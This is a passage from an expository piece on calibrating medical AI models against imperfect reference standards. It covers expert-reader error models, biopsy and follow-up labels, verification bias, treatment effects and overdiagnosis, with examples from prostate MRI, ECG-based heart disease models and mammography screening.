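Suppose that half of the patients are ill and three readers each have *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90. Every reader always spots the tumour in four-fifths of the ill patients, but in the other fifth it is so faint that each reader has only an even chance of seeing it. The three-reader equations then give *a* = 0.073, *b* = 0.974 and a prevalence of 44.6% instead of 50%. The solution overstates the readers' ability to find tumours because it counts as healthy many of the ill patients whom most readers missed. It still fits the frequencies of all eight combinations of answers perfectly.

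A model that is never wrong has a true ECE of zero and, as calculated earlier, an ECE of 7.5% against one such reader's labels. Correcting the labels with the mistaken error rates lowers this only to 5.4%. The developer would get a warning here, because the corrected frequency in the group scored at 0% is −2.6%, which is impossible. With a calibrated model that scores cases at 10% and 90%, the corrected frequencies would be 6.9% and 82.3%. Both are possible, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the model was overconfident in its 90% scores.

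Grouping scans by the model's scores can also violate the two-group equations' assumption that *b* is the same in both groups. If the model gives low scores to the same faint tumours that readers miss, *b* is lower in the low-scoring group. In the example with two readers, suppose that *b* is only 0.60 and 0.50 in that group and everything else stays the same. The equations then estimate the group's prevalence at 3.5% when it is really 10%, which makes clearing low-scoring scans without a radiologist look safer than it is. A hospital that used a referral clinic and a screening programme as its two groups could have the same problem, because patients in the clinic are likely to have more obvious disease.

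*Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* notes that researchers have extended the Dawid–Skene model to also estimate how difficult each case is. With enough readers, this should help with tumours that some of them see, but it can't help with tumours that they all miss. If a group of ill patients looks exactly like healthy ones to every reader, the readings contain nothing that separates the two, and the model labels those patients healthy. These methods find the cases that experts tend to call positive. How closely those match the cases that are actually positive depends on how many errors all the experts share, and estimating that requires evidence from outside the readings.

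### When the disease is rare

The Dutch screening programme described earlier detects about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or about 67 per 10,000. Even if someone knew which women had these cancers, an estimate of *b* near 0.90 from 67 cases would have a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

Uncertainty about *b* mainly affects high scores. In a group where 1% of patients are ill, an error of 3.7 points in *b* changes the corrected frequency by less than 0.05 points. Errors in *a* matter much more in such a group, but *a* is estimated from healthy patients, who are plentiful. Estimating an *a* of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.1 points takes 47,500 of them, which a national programme can supply quickly. Random variation is therefore manageable for a large programme whose only aim is to clear low-risk scans.

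Shared errors are harder to manage, because when disease is rare, even a few can be a large number relative to the ill patients. Suppose 50 of the healthy women in those 10,000 examinations, or 0.5%, have a harmless lump that all three readers mistake for cancer, and the readers' other errors are independent. The three-reader equations then give 116 cancers instead of 67. The same 50 lumps would hardly affect the estimate in a dataset where half of the patients had cancer. Developers often balance their test sets this way, so a correction that works in development could fail in a screening programme.

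### Tests on clinicians' real mistakes

None of the papers on these four methods includes a test with both clinicians' real errors and an independently known truth. Penso's thesis added random errors to the labels of medical images, and Liu and colleagues also created their errors themselves. Hanada and Futami had real errors and benchmark labels to check them against, but crowd workers made those errors while labeling images of animals and vehicles. Gutierrez and Papa had pathology results to check their artificial errors against, but no independent truth for their real bedside ratings.

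Tests with random label errors favour these methods. When a researcher changes 20% of the labels at random, errors are as common among obvious cases as among difficult ones, and a second set of random errors is independent of the first. The methods assume both conditions, and these are the assumptions most likely to fail with real experts. The experiments show convincingly that the corrections work when the assumptions hold, and that ordinary recalibration can do serious damage under the same conditions. They provide much less evidence about whether a hospital could rely on the corrections.

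A direct test would be easy to design. Several radiologists would read the same scans independently, and researchers would estimate each radiologist's *a* and *b* from the readings. They would then compare those estimates, and a model's corrected calibration, with results from biopsies and long follow-up. But anyone with enough of those results to run the test could also use them to calibrate the model directly.

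## Fourth view: calibrate to biopsies, better tests and follow-up

A man with a suspicious prostate scan wants to know whether he has cancer and whether it will harm him. He cares how many radiologists would call the scan positive only because it is evidence about those questions. On the fourth view, if a model gives each of 100 such men an 80% probability of cancer, then biopsies, better tests or follow-up should show that about 80 of them have it.

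### Labels that don't come from the same image

The first three views all rely on experts reading the same image as the model, so a model that detects a tumour no reader can see will look wrong. A biopsy, a different kind of scan, or a lump that appears a year later can show that the model was right. On the fourth view, the model in the earlier example of 100 lesions that divided dermatologists was perfectly calibrated, because its scores matched the biopsy results.

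This advantage disappears if the original reading determines the label. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared a commercial product with radiologists on MRI scans of 252 men in the UK. Men with a negative MRI and no biopsy counted as free of cancer. The radiologists had an AUC of 0.95 and the product 0.91. The radiologists may really have been better, but this reference standard favoured them, because missing a cancer in a man who had no biopsy counted as a correct answer.

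### Tissue and follow-up: prostate cancer

Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, used a more independent reference. They developed an AI system on 9,207 MRI examinations, and tested it on another 1,000, to detect clinically significant prostate cancer, meaning cancer that a pathologist puts in at least the second of five grades of aggressiveness. The reference standard combined tissue results with at least three years of follow-up (median five), so it could include a cancer that every radiologist had missed if it was found during follow-up.

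Sixty-two radiologists from 20 countries read 400 of the test examinations. The AI system had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the radiologists as a group. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' average sensitivity of 89.4%, it raised 50.4% fewer false alarms. With its threshold set to match their specificity, it found 6.8% more of the significant cancers.

The system had no such lead over the radiologists who originally read the scans in routine practice, with the patient's history and advice from colleagues. On all 1,000 test examinations, at the same sensitivity of 96.1%, its specificity was 68.9% and theirs was 69.0%. The researchers write that this did not confirm non-inferiority, although the confidence interval they report lies within the margin they had set. Whether experts are less accurate than a model can therefore depend on how much information they have when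 they read the scan.

These figures don't show whether the system was calibrated, because they depend only on how it ranked the patients. The system gives each man a "likelihood score" from 0 to 100, which is easy to mistake for a probability. For a later experiment, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, researchers converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 10 so that each category held a tenth of a separate group of patients. They call this recalibration, but a 10 on the new scale means only that a patient's score falls in the top tenth for that group, whatever his risk of cancer.

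Researchers do test the calibration of simpler prostate models against biopsy. *Integrating Prostate‐Specific Antigen Density and Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System Scores* describes a model that combines the radiologist's suspicion score with a blood test, a physical examination and the patient's age. Its calibration plot shows generally acceptable agreement between predicted and observed cancer, with modest deviations at intermediate risk. *External Validation of MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Risk Calculators in a Contemporary Pre-Biopsy* (Grießner, Luck and colleagues, 2026) assesses the calibration of two similar calculators on patients who had all had biopsies. Models like these use the radiologist's opinion as an input and the biopsy result as the label, so they can learn how well the opinion predicts the result.

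But biopsies and follow-up are often missing. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of an updated system, used agreement with usual care as its main measure because between a third and two-thirds of the men in each test group had neither a biopsy nor follow-up.

### A better instrument: the heart

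A developer can also label a cheap test with the result of a more informative one. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, is inexpensive and widely available, but it doesn't show the heart's valves or the thickness of its walls. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, shows both. If a patient has had both tests, the echocardiogram can supply the label for the ECG. A clinician still has to interpret the echocardiogram, but can see the valves instead of inferring their condition from the ECG.

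Timothy Poterucha and colleagues used more than a million such pairs to develop EchoNext, a model that uses an ECG to estimate whether a patient has structural heart disease, such as a leaking valve or a weak ventricle. The Loh Down on Science's *AI’s on Pulse Patrol* gives its accuracy as 77%, compared with 64% for cardiologists. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that the cardiologists' accuracy rose to 69% when they saw the model's score.

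Cardiologists' readings of the ECG would make a poor test of this model's calibration. If their errors were equally common in both directions, *a* would be 0.36 and *b* would be 0.64. If 90% of a group of patients had heart disease, only about 61% of the group would get a positive label, and a model that correctly predicted a 90% probability for them would look overconfident by 29 percentage points.

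*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) examined calibration against echocardiograms. The researchers applied EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released version of the model, to 45,878 patients at a different hospital without retraining it. The model gives one probability for any structural heart disease and separate ones for 11 specific conditions. The table compares its average probabilities with how often the echocardiograms showed each condition. The last column gives the averages after a correction.

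| Condition | Patients who had it | Average score as released | Average score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Weak pumping by the left ventricle | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% |

The overall score was close to calibrated, with a calibration slope of 0.93. The slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when scores are too extreme. It fell to 0.79 among patients aged 80 or over, so the scores were less reliable for them. The scores for all 11 specific conditions were far too high. For each condition, giving every patient the average risk would have produced a smaller squared error than the model's probabilities.

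The researchers found the same overestimates on the test set released with the model, so the new hospital was not the cause. The scores behaved as if every condition were about equally common. The correction therefore multiplies the odds given by each patient's score by the odds of having the condition in the training data. If 5% of training cases had a narrowed valve, the training odds are 1 to 19, and a score of 40% becomes about 3.4%. This correction requires no new labels, but recalibrating each score with local echocardiograms worked better for conditions whose frequency differed most from that in the training data, such as fluid around the heart.

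This problem could not be detected from the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients. The AUC for a narrowed aortic valve was 0.78, almost the same as for structural heart disease overall, but the valve score was about eight times too high on average, while the score for structural heart disease was nearly right. Researchers can find such errors with an independent reference standard, but only if they check calibration as well as accuracy.

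All of these patients were referred for an echocardiogram, so the results may not apply to people whose doctors saw no reason to order one. An echocardiogram done months after the ECG may also show disease that developed in between, as Isleyen and Bulut (2026) note in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*. The median gap was only two days, though some patients waited up to a year.

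### Later events: testing for heart attack

When a doctor and a model disagree, the doctor may have information that the model lacks, such as an alarming colour or manner that isn't in the patient's medical record. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) used patients' outcomes to check whether the doctors or the model had been right about heart attacks.

They built a model to predict each patient's probability of a heart attack and looked for cases in which doctors' testing decisions did not fit the predicted risk. This checks the model's calibration among the patients on whom it and the doctors disagree. If doctors test 1,000 patients whom the model puts at 1% risk and find heart disease in about 10, the model was calibrated for those patients and the doctors' suspicion added nothing. If they find it in 100, the doctors had noticed a risk that the model missed.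 Researchers can check the model on high-risk patients whom doctors don't test by looking at what happens to them afterwards.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, while leaving untested predictably high-risk patients who went on to have adverse events, including deaths. A comparison between shifts that happened to test more or fewer patients supported both findings. The doctors seemed to think about risk too simply and to give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

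A model calibrated to the doctors' decisions would have learned both mistakes. The same two researchers had warned of this in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). For the same reason, the later event should be something that happens to the patient, such as death, rather than another decision by the staff. Drukker and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts admission to intensive care. If a hospital admits some groups of patients more readily than others, that bias becomes part of the reference standard.

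### Asking the patient: knee pain

For a symptom such as pain, the patient is the best source of the label. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on an X-ray, but many people with low grades have severe pain. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the grades, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss causes of pain inside the knee.

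American researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. On a pain scale with a standard deviation of about 16 points, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of this gap, and the network's predictions for 43%. The predictions also tracked pain within racial groups, which suggests that the network was not just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and guessing the pain from that.

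Training the network on the radiologists' grades would not have rewarded it for learning anything the grades leave out. The mix of patients in the training data also matters. When the researchers removed all Black patients from it, the network explained only about half as much of the gap as networks trained on diverse sets of the same size.

The result provides little evidence about calibration, since the network predicted a pain score and not a probability. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades, but the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used. Pain is also a different target from osteoarthritis. A developer who replaces the grades with patients' reports better identifies who is in pain, but no longer measures how damaged the joint looks.

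### Cancers found between screening rounds

In breast screening, some of the most informative labels come from women who were given a clear result. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screen, are often found because the woman notices a lump, so they can enter the records without anyone seeing them on a mammogram.

MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,915 women in its analysis, had interval cancers as its main outcome. Its final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest AI score. The AI system also marked suspicious areas. The detection rates in the table are from *Ten Years of Artificial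 Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that the AI group needed 44.2% less reading work.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers in the first two rows. If interval cancers were not counted, both groups would have a sensitivity of 100%. Interval cancers also help interpret the higher detection rate. Screening can find more cancers just by picking up slow-growing ones that might never have caused harm, but that would not reduce the number of cancers that appear between rounds.

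The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, but the reduction could be due to chance. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show whether the AI scores were calibrated.

It does show what would happen to a calibration test that used ordinary double reading as its reference. The double-reading decisions had an *a* of 0.015 and a *b* of 0.738, so no group of mammograms, however high its true risk, could have had more than about 74% positive labels. Germany's programme also relies on two readers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites a similar detection rate for it, 70 to 72% of cancers.

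A more careful panel would probably not find most of the missing cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 of them. Some of those women may not have had a tumour yet, but even an attentive panel would have labelled the ones who did as healthy.

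AI systems give high scores to many such mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the older version. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had found would have seen clear progress, although the newer version was no better at flagging the ones they had missed.

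A model may give a high score before an interval cancer because of something elsewhere in the breast, rather than the tumour. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists therefore checked whether the AI system had marked the right place in the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. The location matters less for calibration. If 5% of women with a certain score develop cancer within two years, 5% is the right estimate of their two-year risk, whatever caused the score.

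### Questions without such a reference

Most cancers, many fractures, many infections and heart-valve disease can be checked against a biopsy, a better test or follow-up. Other conditions can be checked only in part. For retinopathy, follow-up can show whether a patient later loses sight, but not the exact grade of the disease.

Many psychiatric diagnoses have no equivalent of a biopsy. A clinician diagnoses depression from what the patient says and does, using criteria written by a committee of experts. Patients can report how low they feel, much as they can report knee pain, but whether those feelings amount to a disorder remains a matter of judgement. A developer could usefully calibrate a model to later events such as suicide attempts, but the model would then estimate the risk of an attempt, and many people with depression never attempt suicide.

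Management decisions raise a different problem, because doctors see only what happens under the plan they chose. If a patient recovers after surgery, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without it. Randomised trials can compare groups, but they can't establish that an operation was the right choice for a particular patient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates finding abnormalities in images from open-ended work, such as turning a patient's history into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, which both have randomised trials.

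A developer can therefore check a 70% probability that surgery is the right decision only against how often experts would agree. If the model instead predicts whether the patient will walk without pain a year after surgery, the developer can calibrate its probabilities by following patients who have the operation.

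## How reliable and complete biopsies and follow-up are

Biopsies and follow-up can replace expert labels only if they are accurate enough. But pathologists can misread a biopsy, doctors biopsy only some patients, and treatment can prevent the event that follow-up was meant to record. Any of these can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated.

### How often pathologists disagree

Joann Elmore once had a skin biopsy that led to three different diagnoses, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. The experience inspired *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), a study by Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues. In the study, 187 pathologists in ten US states each read 48 of 240 slides, each slide from a different lesion. Three experienced skin pathologists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each lesion. At least eight months later, 118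 of the participants reread all or most of their slides without knowing they had seen them before.

The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each calls for. The table groups the readings by the panel's diagnosis in the third column and by the pathologist's own first answer in the last column.

| Class | Typical example | Readings that matched the panel | Same class on second reading |
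|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Melanoma that has not yet invaded deeper skin | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

If classes IV and V count as "invasive melanoma" and the rest as "not", the study's counts give a single pathologist an *a* of 0.04 and a *b* of 0.69 against the panel. The researchers deliberately included many difficult lesions, and reweighting to the mix seen in ordinary practice lowers *a* to about 0.01 and *b* to 0.68. If these rates held at every score, a model perfectly calibrated to the panel could look overconfident by up to 32 percentage points when tested on one pathologist's labels.

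Everyday pathology is probably more reliable than this study suggests, because the participants saw one slide per lesion and could not order special stains or ask a colleague. Most everyday cases are also easy to diagnose. Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses in practice, mainly because most of the lesions are harmless moles.

Several of the same researchers earlier ran a similar test on breast biopsies, with 115 pathologists and another 240 cases. The participants matched the panel in 96% of readings of invasive cancer and 84% of readings of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. They matched it in only 48% of readings of atypia, meaning abnormal cells that fall short of cancer. They called atypia less serious than the panel did in 35% of readings and more serious in 17%. A single pathologist's label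 is therefore close to a panel's for invasive breast cancer but not for the borderline conditions that screening often finds. The three panel members agreed on only 75% of cases before discussion, and nobody had shown that the panel's final diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did.

More recent work on melanoma found the same pattern. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues asked eight expert pathologists to diagnose 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. The panel classed 73 lesions as non-invasive melanoma, but only 10 of them unanimously. For a third of the invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick, no diagnosis had a majority, so the most experienced pathologist decided.

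The panel disagreed with the hospitals' original diagnoses in 14.9% of cases overall, but in only 5.7% at one hospital, where two people had to confirm every melanoma and pathologists routinely used special stains on suspicious lesions. That hospital may have had easier cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra checks lowered the disagreement rate. Still, a second pathologist and better stains are cheaper improvements than collecting a new dataset.

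### Whether early cancer has a right answer

Reading biopsies more carefully may not show which tumours will do harm. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that early cancer has no gold standard. In passages quoted by Healthcare IT News, they explain that patients and doctors care whether a tumour will go on to cause symptoms and, if untreated, death. A pathologist defines cancer by how the tissue looks at one moment. A model trained on pathologists' labels may therefore become more consistent than the pathologists without getting any better at predicting which tumours will do harm.

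Adamson and Welch propose that a diverse panel of pathologists should label each biopsy, and that models should learn three categories: all agree it is cancer, all agree it is not, and the panel disagrees. In *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, an opinion article in the Miami Herald, they add that doctors and patients could consider gentler treatment for the disputed cases.

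The third category accurately describes a borderline biopsy, and a developer can calibrate a model's probability of disagreement like any other probability. But the share of cases in this category depends on how many pathologists sit on the panel. A panel of three would have disagreed on 25% of the breast biopsies, and a panel of eight would have disagreed on 46.5% of the German skin lesions. The two studies used different diseases and categories, but adding members to any panel can't reduce the number of disputed cases and may increase it.

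The category also makes the developer rely on expert opinion again. Adamson and Welch think patients with a disputed early cancer should be more optimistic than those whose cancer is obvious to every pathologist. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by following both groups. Until they do, a disputed label is better evidence of disagreement among pathologists than of the patient's prognosis.

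Their objection is strongest for small, early tumours and much weaker for large invasive cancers, which almost every pathologist recognises and which usually cause harm if untreated.

### When doctors choose whom to biopsy

Even if pathologists never made a mistake, their diagnoses would cover only the patients doctors sent for biopsy. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 skin lesions a 30% probability of cancer, and 300 of them are cancers, so the model is well calibrated. Doctors biopsy the 400 most worrying lesions and find 240 cancers. The other 60 cancers are among the 600 lesions they don't biopsy.

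| How the developer treats the 600 lesions without a biopsy | Estimated cancers | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 240 of 400 | 60% |
| Counts them all as benign | 240 of 1,000 | 24% |
| Tests a random 100, finds about 10 cancers and scales up | 240 + 60 of 1,000 | 30% |

The first method makes the correct score look 30 percentage points too low, and the second makes it look 6 points too high. Recalibrating to either result would make the model worse. The random sample removes this verification bias because each of its 100 lesions represents six of the 600, regardless of why the doctors passed them over. Chance still affects the result, but about 95% of such samples would give a frequency within roughly 3 points of 30%.

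*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 diagnostic studies in major medical journals.

### Correcting for the missing biopsies

Without a random sample, researchers often use a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. It assumes that patients without a biopsy resemble biopsied patients with the same test result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. An imaging test is abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 of these find cancer in 50. The test is normal in the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of these find cancer in five.

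Among the patients with biopsies, the test detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction applies the cancer rates found in these patients to everyone with the same test result. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal results would have cancer, or 67 patients, as would one-eighth of the 400 with normal results, or another 50. The test would then have detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Pavlou and colleagues cite a real study of a heart scan in which a similarly large correction lowered sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%.

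Unlike sensitivity, calibration concerns how common the disease is at each score. In the example, the correction leaves those frequencies unchanged at two-thirds and one-eighth. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that such frequencies are already unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the reference test. If a hospital chose patients for biopsy only by the model's score, a developer could check calibration at each score using just the biopsied patients.

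Doctors usually see more than the score. All 1,000 lesions in the earlier example had the same score, yet the doctors picked out those most likely to be cancer. Suppose they could do this because 250 of the lesions had bled. Of these, 225 were cancers, compared with 75 of the other 750. The doctors biopsied all 250 lesions that had bled and a random 150 of the others. They found 225 cancers in the first group and 15 in the second, for a total of 240.

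If the records show which lesions had bled, an extended version of the correction works. The biopsies found cancer in 10% of the lesions that had not bled, so the 600 without a biopsy should contain about 60 cancers, which brings the total to the correct 300. If nobody recorded the bleeding, the correction can use only the score. It then applies the 60% rate to the 600 as well, so the observed frequency stays at 60%.

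De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't test whether unrecorded information influenced which patients got the reference test, because nobody recorded it. They recommend collecting as much detail as possible about why doctors ordered the test. Multiple imputation, which fills in several plausible results for each patient who lacks one, can then use many of these details at once. Researchers can also recalculate their results under different assumptions about what the doctors might have noticed, which gives a range of possible answers but doesn't identify the right one.

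The correction is also unstable when biopsies find few cancers among patients with normal results. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of five in the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test, mostly those with high test results. The corrected AUC was about as imprecise as the AUC from a study of 100 people who all had the reference test.

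### What follow-up misses

Researchers often use follow-up for patients who have no biopsy, which gives a study two reference standards that can disagree. De Groot and colleagues give the example of appendicitis. If a pathologist finds a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have healed by itself, the tissue label is "appendicitis", but follow-up without surgery would have recorded a healthy patient. They argue that follow-up may answer the more useful question, but doctors can't ethically withhold surgery from everyone to see what happens.

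Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which the result depended on the reference standard. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and 91% of those had no clot. The other 74 had no sign of a clot during a year of follow-up, and including them raised the figure to 96%. A model that gave these patients a 4% risk of a clot would look calibrated against the combined standard, but 4% is less than half the 9% found by angiography alone. De Groot and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report results separately for each reference standard.

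Follow-up also takes time. If half of a group have a disease and only 60% of those cases are diagnosed within a year, the observed frequency at one year is 30%, and a correct score of 50% looks too high. Waiting longer finds more cases, which raises *b*, but it also includes disease that began after the scan, which raises *a*. A developer can partly avoid this problem by having the model predict whether disease will be diagnosed within a stated period, such as two years, instead of whether it is present today.

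Some patients are also lost to follow-up. In a study of scans for appendicitis that Pavlou and colleagues cite, 63 of 589 patients (10.7%) had no final diagnosis. The researchers calculated the results twice, counting all missing patients first as ill and then as healthy. This is a safe way to handle missing outcomes, but it can leave a very wide range for low scores. If 5% of patients with known outcomes are ill and 10.7% of outcomes are missing, the frequency of illness in the whole group could be anywhere from 4.5% to 15.2%.

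### When treatment changes the outcome

Complete follow-up can still mislead if doctors act on the model's predictions. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and the model correctly predicts that risk. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 200 patients have a heart attack instead of 400. The observed frequency is 20%, so the correct prediction looks 20 percentage points too high.

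Recalibrating the model to 20% could be dangerous. A doctor who mistook the new score for the risk without treatment might withhold the treatment that had kept the patient's risk low. Selective treatment can also reverse the ranking of patients. If doctors treat only those with a risk above 30%, the patients at 40% may have fewer heart attacks than the untreated patients at 25%.

The developer first needs to decide whether the model should predict risk under current care or risk without treatment. Risk under current care is easier to check because it can be measured directly from patients' records, but the model may need recalibrating whenever care changes, including when doctors start to use the model. Risk without treatment is more useful for deciding whom to treat, but it is harder to observe. Untreated patients usually differ from treated ones, so estimating this risk from untreated patients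 brings back the problem that doctors' reasons for their decisions may be unrecorded.

The control group of a randomised trial avoids that problem, but trials often exclude older and sicker patients, and withholding a treatment that doctors know to work is unethical. A developer can also correct the observed frequency using the treatment's known effect. Suppose the risk without treatment is 40%. If treatment halves the risk, the developer observes 20% and doubles it to get the correct 40%. But if treatment cuts the risk by only 40%, the observed frequency is 24%, and a developer who assumes that treatment halves the risk will arrive at 48%.

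A biopsy before treatment avoids this difficulty for a model that predicts whether a disease is present now. But the biopsy can't show what would have happened without treatment.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. *Lost in digitization*, a systematic review of digital pathology, explains that further investigation can show a false positive to be an error, whereas an overdiagnosed abnormality meets the pathological criteria for the disease. None of the 12 studies in the review reported how much overdiagnosis there was.

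Suppose a model gives each of 100 lesions an 80% probability of cancer. Biopsies confirm cancer in 80 of them, and 20 of those cancers would never have harmed the patient. The model is perfectly calibrated to the biopsies, but the probability of a harmful cancer is 60%. Since doctors treat most of the 80 patients, nobody can tell which 20 didn't need treatment.

Adamson and Welch expect AI to make overdiagnosis more common, because models will find subtler abnormalities and so lead to more biopsies of borderline tissue. Testing calibration against biopsy results would not reveal this, since each harmless cancer that the pathologist confirmed would count as a success.

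One partial remedy is to predict only aggressive cancers, as the prostate system described earlier does. But a tumour's grade is also a pathologist's judgement, and some high-grade tumours may not cause harm before the patient dies of something else. Careful monitoring without immediate treatment can show how some low-risk tumours develop, but doctors choose which patients to monitor. Long randomised trials can estimate how many cancers found by screening would otherwise never have come to light, but only for the whole group.

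### Verifying a random share of cases

The most informative way to check whether ordinary biopsy and follow-up records are complete enough would be to give the reference test to a small random sample of all cases, including those that look benign. Researchers would select these cases before doctors decided whom to biopsy, so that signs missing from the record could not influence the selection.

Even a prospective study can verify too few negative results to correct for verification bias. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a prostate screening study in which 403 men had complete results from three tests, and a positive result on any of them led to a recommendation for biopsy. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged his scan. The usual correction would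 have to infer the condition of the other 220 from his result alone. Day and colleagues note the standard advice to verify a random share of people with negative results. Biopsying 22 of the 221 men this way would have helped a lot, but even if none of the 22 had cancer, up to about 13% of the group still could have.

Checking low scores requires far larger samples. If 1% of patients in a group have cancer, biopsies of 100 randomly chosen patients from it will find no cancer 37% of the time. Estimating that 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 patients. A hospital would struggle to collect that many alone, but many hospitals could each contribute a few cases a month.

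Random biopsies are not always possible. De Groot and colleagues point out that a doctor has no target for the needle if a scan shows nothing suspicious, and that some reference tests are too risky for patients who are probably healthy. For these patients, researchers could use the best harmless test available, such as an MRI scan, and follow a random sample of them long enough to find most of the disease that the test missed. The researchers would also need to report how many people refused, because selective refusals would bring back the bias.

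The same method can measure reading errors. A hospital could send a random share of its biopsy slides, including those first called benign, to several other pathologists who don't know the original diagnosis or the model's score. If they nearly always agree, as pathologists do on invasive breast cancer, the hospital's own diagnoses are good enough to calibrate to. For early melanoma they will often disagree, and only the patients' later health can show whose diagnosis was more useful.

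## Whether labels can show that a model has passed its experts

Random biopsies and long follow-up are expensive, so developers want to know from expert labels alone whether a model has become more accurate than the experts. Whether they can depends on whether the model and the experts make mistakes on the same cases.

Suppose yes/no labels are right 90% of the time and a model is right 97% of the time, with errors independent of the label errors. The model agrees with the labels when both are right (0.97 × 0.90 = 87.3% of cases) or both are wrong (0.03 × 0.10 = 0.3%), a total of 87.6%. A model that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, agrees with the labels 100% of the time but is right only 90% of the time.

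| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the labels | 97% | 87.6% |
| Errs only where the labels are also wrong | 97% | 93% |
| Copies every label error and adds errors of its own | 87% | 97% |
| Copies every label error and adds none | 90% | 100% |

A developer who chose models by their agreement with the labels would prefer either of the copying models to either of the more accurate ones. The agreement rate measures how often a model and the labels differ, but not which is right when they do. The model with independent errors is right in 78% of its disagreements with the labels, and the 87% model is right in none.

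### Learning from labels that are often wrong

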